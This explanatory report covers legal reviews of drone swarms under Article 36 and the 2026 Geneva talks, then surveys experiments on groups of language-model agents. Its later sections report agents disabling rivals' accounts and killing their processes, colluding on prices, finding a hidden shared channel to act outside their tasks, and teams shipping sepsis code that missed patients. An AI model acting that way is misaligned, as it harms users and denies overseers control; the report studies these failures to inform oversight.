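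More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not. States outside the treaty can also review their weapons, and the US military has done so since 1974, three years before the Protocol. Ukraine's delegate said at talks in Geneva that some non-parties have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Verbruggen warned in 2019 that many EU members lacked adequate procedures, although all of them have a duty to review new weapons. It was also unclear whether each partner in a joint weapons programme did its own review.

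Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings. Few do, so outsiders usually can't learn what size of swarm a state approved or on what evidence.

The duty to review falls on states, not manufacturers. A state that buys a swarm abroad must review it even if the seller's government has already done so, and may have to do this without the source code. According to a later United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the Geneva group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

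### How a review proceeds

Article 36 sets no procedure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published a guide in 2006. In outline, a reviewer following it would:

1. Describe the weapon and its normal or expected use. The reviewer need not consider every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.
2. Check whether a specific rule bans this kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
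3. Check the general rules against unnecessary suffering and against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
4. Determine whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, either because nobody can direct it at a specific military target or because nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
5. Approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions on its use.

The fourth step concerns the weapon itself rather than a user's decision to misuse it. A rifle passes even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd. The usual example of a weapon that fails is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which was accurate enough to hit a city but not a chosen factory in it.

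Approving a weapon doesn't make every attack with it lawful. Before each attack, commanders must distinguish military from civilian targets, take precautions, and refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The reviewer of a rifle can leave these judgements to its user. When a swarm has lost contact with its operators, software handles some of them, so the reviewer has to examine how well it does so.

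### Ten drones, then a hundred

A hypothetical army develops an attack drone with a one-kilogram charge and plans to use ten at a time. The drones spread out over a square two kilometres on each side and look for armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. Each drone steers partly in response to neighbours within 300 metres, and the drones divide up targets through an auction conducted by radio. If they lose contact with their operator, they continue the mission until the 30 minutes are up, then land and disarm.

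The army's lawyers see records of 300 test flights with ten drones. No drone left the square or attacked a civilian vehicle, so the lawyers approve the weapon. A year later, the army launches a hundred of these drones over the same square with the same software.

Some answers from the original review still hold. The charge causes the same injuries as before, and no treaty bans the larger group. If each drone reliably stays inside the square, the whole group of a hundred will too.

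Other answers change with the size of the swarm, even if the drones never affect one another. At 95 percent confidence, 300 clean flights by a swarm of ten cannot rule out an attack on a wrong target in just under 1 percent of flights, or about 0.1 percent for each drone. At that rate, a swarm of a hundred would attack at least one wrong target in about 9.5 percent of its flights. This doesn't make the larger swarm unlawful, since a hundred shells also produce more misses than ten. But a commander who relied on the 1 percent figure would badly underestimate the danger to civilians from each flight.

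The number of unexploded charges also grows with the size of the swarm. If 2 percent of the drones crash with a live charge, a swarm of ten leaves an average of one behind every five flights, and a swarm of a hundred leaves an average of two per flight. Verbruggen points out that drones shot down in battle could kill civilians later or make land unusable.

More seriously, the tests may hardly have exercised the swarm's local rules. If ten drones are scattered at random over the square, each has an average of 0.6 neighbours within 300 metres, compared with seven if there are a hundred drones. Most drones in the test flights would have spent much of their time with no neighbours to respond to, so the records provide little evidence of what happens when every drone responds to several others at once. Experiments with laboratory robots have also shown that a larger swarm can be less reliable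 than a small one.

Jamming could also stop the auction, and every drone may then choose the most conspicuous vehicle. With one kilogram of explosive on each drone, a swarm of a hundred could bring a hundred kilograms to one spot. A legal review that assessed only the effects of one or two charges beside a house would not cover this case.

### Which thing the lawyers approved

If each drone counts as the weapon, the army has only bought 90 more of a weapon it had already reviewed, but if the whole swarm does, the extra drones have changed the weapon. A lawyer could also treat the mass attack as a new method of warfare, which Article 36 covers separately. In that case, a review would be due even if the weapon were not new.

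Verbruggen argues that swarms should be judged as platforms or systems of platforms rather than as munitions, because the drones can do many things after launch and respond to one another. Even when a human selects the targets, the drones may have some freedom in how they attack. Trusilo, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the same difficulty in practice. In 2020, evaluators used a Swiss-supported method to assess the ethical risks of four robotic systems, and had to ask how such an assessment could fully deal with emergent behaviour.

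In September 2026, states at the Geneva talks adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that could cover a whole swarm. It describes such a system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing, although the group's chair said they did (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

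Sari is concerned that the parts of a network may change roles during an operation. One sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third device strikes, but the next attack may involve three different devices. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. An unarmed scout drone might need an Article 36 review merely because it could pass a target to an armed one, and Sari finds it unclear whether the states intended this.

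Lawyers reviewing the hundred drones can assess both the single drone and the swarm. They can examine one drone to assess the injuries its charge would cause, but they need evidence about the whole swarm at its intended size to assess how many charges might land in one place.

### When an old approval no longer applies

The ICRC's 2006 guide includes modified weapons among those that need review. Deciding which changes require a review is hard, since programmers may update a drone's software every week.

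A draft discussed in Geneva called for reviews of modifications with a substantial impact on how a weapon finds, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain preferred the word "material", which it said was more familiar to the lawyers who carry out such reviews. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session, the chair of the talks adopted that word throughout the text because "substantially" was ambiguous. Both tests depend on the effect of a change rather than the amount of new code. This suits swarms, because changing one number in the spacing rule could alter the whole formation, while rewriting the battery display might have no effect on it. But engineers often have to test the group to learn whether a change is material, as the conflicting repairs to Adaptive Swarm showed.

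Mixed fleets make this harder, because no army will test all the combinations. With three models of drone, there are 66 ways to make up a swarm of ten and 5,151 ways to make up a swarm of a hundred. The same numbers apply to three versions of the software, and jamming could produce such a mixture by interrupting an update.

Lawyers can approve a swarm for a range of conditions, such as five to twenty drones of one model, all with the same software, over an area of at least four square kilometres. The lower limit on the number of drones matters too, because a swarm loses drones as it attacks. A swarm of 100 may pass through every smaller size, and jamming may split it into groups of 60 and 40. Testing only at full strength would miss failures that appear later in the flight.

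The army could also launch its hundred drones as ten groups of ten, each over its own square, with software that ignores drones from other groups. The old approval would then cover most of what happens, as long as the groups stay far enough apart not to collide or mistake one another for targets. The army would give up some of the advantage of a large swarm in return for behaviour it has already tested.

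### Evidence from a sample of flights

To reach the same statistical confidence at the new size, the army would need another 300 flights with a hundred drones each, or 30,000 individual drone flights instead of 3,000. Five flights without a failure would cost far less but provide very little evidence. Exhaustive checking by computer becomes infeasible well below a hundred drones because the number of possible states grows too quickly (state explosion), so reviewers will probably have to rely largely on simulation.

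States at the Geneva talks disagreed about how demanding the simulations should be. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine supported requiring them to be realistic, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain wanted simulations only where necessary, because other tests might establish a weapon's performance. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected to removing the word "variable" from a passage on test environments, because a state could then test in a narrow range of conditions unlike those of actual use.

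A thousand simulated flights in still air would satisfy a rule that only required simulation, but they would reveal little about how the hundred drones would behave in a gusty valley, where each has to avoid seven neighbours. A useful review would compare the simulator with at least a few real flights at full size and check whether it had predicted how closely the drones bunched together.

The US Department of Defense set out more detailed testing duties in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires realistic testing to ensure that a weapon:

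- works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or obtains further instructions;
- is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

The first duty would rule out a test programme with only random disturbances, since a deliberate opponent can cause far more failures. Under the second, a swarm without outside control has to stop because it can't obtain further instructions.

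The directive also requires new tests when a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs their approval again only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. This list does not include the number of weapons used together, so officials could disagree about whether a hundred drones have a different mission from ten or are the same weapon in larger numbers. The directive also doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough.

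### Whether a review can cover behaviour nobody has seen

The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those designed or used in a way that keeps people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off. The ICRC (2026) later published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

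Under these proposals, the imaginary army could not have increased its swarm tenfold without considering scale. The swarm would also fail the supervision requirement once it lost contact, unless it stopped attacking. However, the ICRC's word "sufficiently" requires someone to make a judgement about each weapon, probably the same lawyers who carry out Article 36 reviews.

Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, three specialists in weapons law, argued in a 2023 article that reviews can address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons if states adapt them. Because an autonomous weapon carries out parts of targeting, reviewers should test it against the rules on attacks as well as the rules on weapons. They should also start early in development and repeat the review as the weapon changes. This could have caught the increase from ten drones to a hundred. But it depends on each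 state rigorously reviewing a weapon it has already paid for, and no outsider checks the findings.

Critics object that no review before a weapon is fielded can cover emergent behaviour. Verbruggen writes that if a swarm works out its own strategy for a mission, nobody can guarantee that the mission will comply with every principle of the law of armed conflict. An aircraft's crew can check the target again just before firing and may see that a bus has stopped beside it, but a swarm operator may have only a delayed and incomplete picture, and has none after losing contact.

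Defenders of reviews reply that the law requires the effects of an attack to be foreseeable, but not the path of each drone. A gunner can't predict where each fragment of a shell will fly, but can estimate how far the fragments will reach and whom they may hit. According to the United Nations transcript, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute similarly said that the law of armed conflict contains no separate requirement of predictability, but that the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm depend on people being able to foresee an attack's effects.

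This reply is convincing when designers can limit an effect by restricting each drone separately. For example, they could divide the two-kilometre square into a hundred cells, each 200 metres across, and let each drone attack only inside its own cell. Each drone carries one charge, so no more than one charge could land in any cell, whatever pattern the swarm formed. The lawyers could verify this without knowing which drone won each auction. But a navigation error of 100 metres could put a charge in the wrong cell, and only one drone could attack three tanks parked in the same cell. The rule also removes much of the coordination that the army wanted from a swarm.

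The reply is weaker when the limits allow very different outcomes. If a village lies inside the square, a commander who trusts that the drones will stay there still doesn't know whether to expect no civilian deaths or twenty. The commander needs an estimate to judge whether the harm would be excessive, and that estimate depends on how the group distributes its attacks.

The law requires attackers to cancel an attack if they find that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, but nobody can cancel an attack by a swarm that has lost contact. The danger to civilians therefore depends heavily on how long the swarm searches. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 22 percent during a 30-minute search and 4 percent during a five-minute search. A reviewer who could not predict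 the swarm's movements could still reduce the danger considerably by approving only the shorter search.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

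A draft debated that week called for weapons to be predictable, explainable and traceable. Some delegations objected that these terms had no agreed legal meaning. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain suggested "sufficiently predictable". The qualifier is important for swarms because a government could read an unqualified demand for predictability as excluding every swarm whose drones choose their own paths. "Sufficiently predictable" lets the government ask instead whether it can foresee what matters for the attack.

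At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is close to the argument about effects and paths, although governments could have very different ideas of what it means to understand a swarm well enough to approve it.

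The report also covers legal reviews, but it is not binding. Shortly before its adoption, Turkey said that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as customary law, which can bind states outside a treaty. By contrast, Ukraine had earlier that week called weapons review an emerging standard of international law that the text could help develop.

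The report's description of an autonomous weapon is based on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The chair distinguished between attacks in which the planners pick out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attacks in which they give the weapon a category and let it find examples. A swarm that can only assign its drones to six vehicles an operator has selected might therefore fall outside the description, while a swarm that searches for any armoured vehicle falls within it if it can kill without an operator's intervention. Both swarms could have the same flocking rules and the same problems with jamming, so the description is a poor guide to which swarms need testing as a group.

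Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

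The Convention's Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November, had to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. But the conference decides by consensus, so a majority of the Convention's 128 parties was not enough. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the United States was among those opposed to a specific mandate for a binding treaty.

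*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened the wording in stages through the last night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became a proposal for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the states had dropped them. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

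Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while Løvold called it a setback. The states now have a mandate to draft a text. It could include a common rule on when a larger or updated swarm needs a new review, and extend that rule to countries that never joined Additional Protocol I. But any participating state can block it.

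## Experiments on populations of interacting language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Companies run such agents in teams, and agents that work for different people interact through shared calendars, codebases and markets. Researchers can run the same team many times and read every message, which nobody can do with a drone swarm in battle. Experiments on these agents are therefore a good way to test whether members that behave well alone also behave well as a group.

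*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof that two agents can each be safe on every input when run alone, yet form an unsafe system when they can send each other numbers. For example, one agent might have access to a company's passwords but not the internet, and another to the internet but not the passwords. Neither could leak a password alone, but the first could send one to the second, which could then post it online. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but only experiments can show how often ordinary agents form them.

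### A preference that appears only in the group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. Two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from the same list. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains the results of its last five encounters but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

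Every agent in a group ran on the same model, either one of three Llama models from Meta or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters soon settled on one, as did groups of up to 200. Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good.

To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. After one encounter, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, whether it was Q or M.

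The bias appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. A neutral agent would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second. Agents with some experience therefore played M slightly more often, their partners adopted it, and the group tended to settle on M.

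An ordinary test, which starts each agent with an empty memory, would have missed this bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead measured how a single agent responds to every possible memory, then simulated groups from those measurements. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can predict such group effects from safety tests of single agents.

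Researchers can thus predict what a group will do from tests of single agents if they test them in every state the group could put them in. With two letters and a memory of five encounters, there are 1,024 full memories to test. With ten letters there are ten billion, and with ordinary text there is no practical limit. The same state explosion makes it impractical to check robot swarms exhaustively.

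Group size also mattered in the simulations. Llama agents choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" individually preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In most cases, larger groups were more predictable because chance mattered less, and above a certain size every simulated group settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, though, large Llama groups often failed to agree. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related trend for opinions in groups of 20 to 500, where the majority's pull stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

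Even a predictable group can be easy for a few agents to redirect. Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. With one of the models, groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

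Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Indirect tipping* (2026) that, in groups of agents running one model, 3 percent of the agents could switch the group from one convention to another, while the reverse switch took more than 63 percent. Some conventions that withstood a direct challenge could be replaced in two stages, through a third convention. The indirect route rarely took less effort overall, but its existence means that testing a convention against only one alternative can overstate its stability.

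### Agents that make the same mistake at once

The agents in the naming game influenced one another, but agents that run on the same model can also fail together without any contact, just as seven drones with the same program might all dive at the same vehicle. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began work on a game at the same time and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue with automatic requests. The system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests made in one run.

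Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the loss caused by such uniformity. Nine agents each had one round left to submit one job to either of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine agents received the same correct evidence that A was working again after a failure, and none could see what the others chose.

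With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so the group completed about six jobs and left B idle. The fifth model's agents favoured B and completed fewer than five jobs. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 74 percent, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Each agent's choice was reasonable given what it knew, but the group completed fewer jobs because nearly all the agents made the same choice.

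The researchers then put a random number in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the average number of completed jobs depended on whether the agents' numbers differed:

| Number in the prompt | Jobs completed, out of a possible eight |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 |

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved in a similar way, but two other models hardly changed. A random number is therefore a simple remedy, but it has to be tested again for each model. Drones that have lost their radio links could use their serial numbers for the same purpose, with a written rule that assigns each number a sector. Such a rule would be more reliable than counting on a model to use the number.

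Uniformity also weakens majority votes. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts the correlation between agents on the same model at 0.68, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$, or about 1.5, however many agents vote. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

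Using models from several companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds that their errors correlate at between 0.74 and 0.82. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on the baseline. Two models that both get every easy question right and every hard one wrong agree completely, even if neither has influenced the other and they share no training data. This objection matters for explaining the agreement, but a vote among such models loses the benefit of extra voters whatever the explanation.

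### Work that no agent checked

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals.

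A single agent wrote the whole program in some runs. In others, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. The coders could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

| Anthropic model | Sepsis task: team's shortfall in cases caught |
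|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap in this task but the smallest in a second one, where agents built a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Its gap there was 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An engineer who had measured the gap on one task could not have predicted it on the other. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 also scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, while most of the newer models showed smaller gaps.

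The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each coder finished its own part, but often no agent ran the complete program on real data. An agent that noticed the program was missing patients was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone, and might treat it as another agent's job. The team could therefore fail even when every coder followed its instructions, much as the three robots lost contact while obeying the alpha algorithm.

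Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This adjustment can't prove that those behaviours caused the difference, and it relied on another language model to label them. The behaviours also explained the recommender results less well. The remedies provide better evidence because the researchers changed the teams directly.

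Several plausible remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's work, even with a focus on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, raising the sepsis score by an average of 26 points. A safety document written by the project manager added 15 points on its own, apparently by making the coders more cautious. Together, the safety lead and the document added 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks.

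These results support giving one member both the duty and the power to check the team's work as a whole, but they don't show that the team would stay safe if it lost that member. The study covers only Anthropic's models. "Safer" here means closer to what a single agent would have chosen, and the safer results came at a higher cost per patient.

### One agent for each user

Srinivasan's teams shared a goal, as a swarm does. Agents that serve different people often don't, so they are not a swarm in the sense used for drones, but they still compete for the same resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams with one agent per user against a single coordinator that served everyone. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The results for Anthropic's Opus 5 were:

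| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget for overnight computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64 percent | 30 percent |
| Programmers share a queue before a software release | Value of merged work, relative to the best possible | 92 percent | 81 percent |
| Urgent patients share a full clinic calendar | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 percent | 71 percent |
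| Friends share a food order or a trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | – |

In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. The average number of active agents therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams had different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop, but a test with four agents would still have been a poor guide to a team of sixteen.

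Being able to communicate did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents scored 81 percent without a message channel and 70 percent with one in matched runs, perhaps because agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes. In the food and travel setting, counting the messages sent would have made coordination look much better than it was. The special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

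These agents did badly because of how they were organised and instructed, and the right change depended on the particular failure. In the computing setting, a team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator. But rerunning failed orders and letting only a lead check out barely helped Opus 5 teams, which honoured 47 percent of the requests, compared with 46 percent without any changes. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 percent. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's.

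### How errors spread through a team

Teams can also do better than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Team performance ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent's in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70 percent worse in a planning game where each step depends on the one before.

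They also estimated from the agents' records how much each structure amplifies errors:

| Structure | Error amplification in the records | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6 percent |
| Independent agents whose answers are simply combined | 17.2 | 37.0 percent |
| All agents discuss with one another | 7.8 | 47.7 percent |
| Coordinator plus some discussion between agents | 5.1 | 45.2 percent |
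| Coordinator checks the agents' work | 4.4 | 46.3 percent |

The figure of 17.2 reflects extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often agents fail. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. The structure with the second-highest amplification solved the most tasks, and amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers allowed for other factors. Their statistical model picked the best structure in 87 percent of cases not used to build it, but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. Engineers could use it to choose a structure, but it would only weakly predict how well a particular team will do, and the largest teams studied had nine agents.

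*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread fastest in teams with a central hub, which seems to contradict the advantage of a coordinator. Both results could hold if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks what it passes on. A hub can stop an error before it reaches the other agents, but any error it misses goes to all of them. In a team without a hub, the error spread more slowly but still reached 98 percent of the system by the end. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites studies in which a hierarchy coped with faulty agents better than open discussion did, and in which a moderate number of links between agents worked best.

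That work also distinguishes teams that repeat a task from teams that divide it. If ten agents answer the same question and one makes a mistake, the others may correct it. If each agent instead does a different tenth of the job and is right 95 percent of the time, the whole job is right only about 60 percent of the time, assuming independent errors.

Even a team that shares everything may ignore its best-informed member. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts that together pointed to one option, while the facts all four held pointed to another. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and those on other models 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In a separate test, some agents trusted a source that repeatedly lied. Making agents more sceptical would protect them from the liar but also make them more likely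 to ignore a lone member who is right. Drones that discard extreme reports face the same trade-off.

### Where the comparison with drones breaks down

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

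Both drones and software agents miscoordinate, for instance when all the drones choose the same target or all the agents choose the same server. Conflict can arise within a swarm if a new goal reaches only half the drones before jamming begins. Anthropic tested a similar conflict in software, where three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, although 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 eventually ended in a truce.

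Language-model agents can collude, which has no obvious counterpart among drones that follow flocking rules. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents that were supposed to compete agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading public listings. Agents can agree on almost anything when they exchange open-ended text, while a drone's rule for keeping its distance only controls its spacing.

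Drone messages are also easier to check than text. Positions and speeds have a limited range of sensible values, so a receiver can reject a message in which a quadcopter reports flying at 900 metres per second. Text has no such range, and it can contain instructions as well as information. Drones can travel only so far and must land when their batteries run out, whereas a software agent can contact thousands of others at once and keep running for as long as someone pays for the computing.

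Software agents are much easier to study than drones. Researchers can log their messages, pause them and restart them from the same point, and can test the same program that people will use. A drone out of contact may keep a log, but nobody can read it until someone recovers the drone. Repeated tests of agents still take time, since one pass through 74 of Paliskara's scenarios in all the team formations takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another.

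The ability to pause every agent also depends on who runs them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish agents under a single authority, agents under several cooperating authorities, and agents in open environments. An earlier report from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covers only the first case. In an open environment such as a market, no one may be able to log or stop all the agents. An overseer would then be in much the same position as an operator who has lost contact with a drone swarm.

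### What follows for oversight

Organisations should test a group of agents at the size they will use. In experiments, biases reversed and participation fell as groups grew. These results directly support testing at that size, but they don't yet show how much harm it would prevent. If a group changes size during use, as a swarm does when it loses drones, organisations should test it across the whole range of sizes.

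Overseers could also monitor things they can't see in any single agent's record, such as the share of agents that are active, how many make the same choice, and whether any agent has tested the finished product. Researchers have linked some of these to poor results, but nobody in these studies used them to trigger an alarm. The argument for such alarms relies partly on an analogy with measures of whether a swarm is still connected.

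Some experimental evidence supports limiting which agents can influence which others, because team structure changed how fast errors spread. But the best structure varied with the task, so fewer links are not always safer. Limits also work only on channels that the designers know about. Flint and colleagues, in their 2026 work on conventions, cite a case in which agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed their own conventions within hours, and within days agreed on a course of action outside their tasks. Proofs support using filters that discard extreme values on numbers, but applying these filters to text is only an analogy.

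Assigning responsibility has the most direct evidence in its favour of all these measures. The person or agent responsible needs the authority to change the result, and the failed checkout experiment shows that the role must also address the actual problem. These experiments did not test what happens when a team loses its lead. A succession rule like those for swarm leaders might help, but it could fail in the same way if the team split.

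Stopping conditions that need no outside signal have the weakest support. Srinivasan's teams stopped when they had no tasks left, or when they reached a limit on time or rounds. But the analysis excluded runs that timed out, so the results don't show what state those teams left their work in. An automatic stop went wrong in Paliskara's clinic, where the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With one model, this left 75 calls unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

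A stopping rule therefore needs to specify who takes over the unfinished work, just as a drone's rule has to specify where the drone will land. The shared platform should enforce the rule, rather than each agent. If each of 80 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to stop, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one carried on. Access rights that expire after an hour would stop all 80 from changing shared files, even if some kept running, as long as no agent could renew its own.
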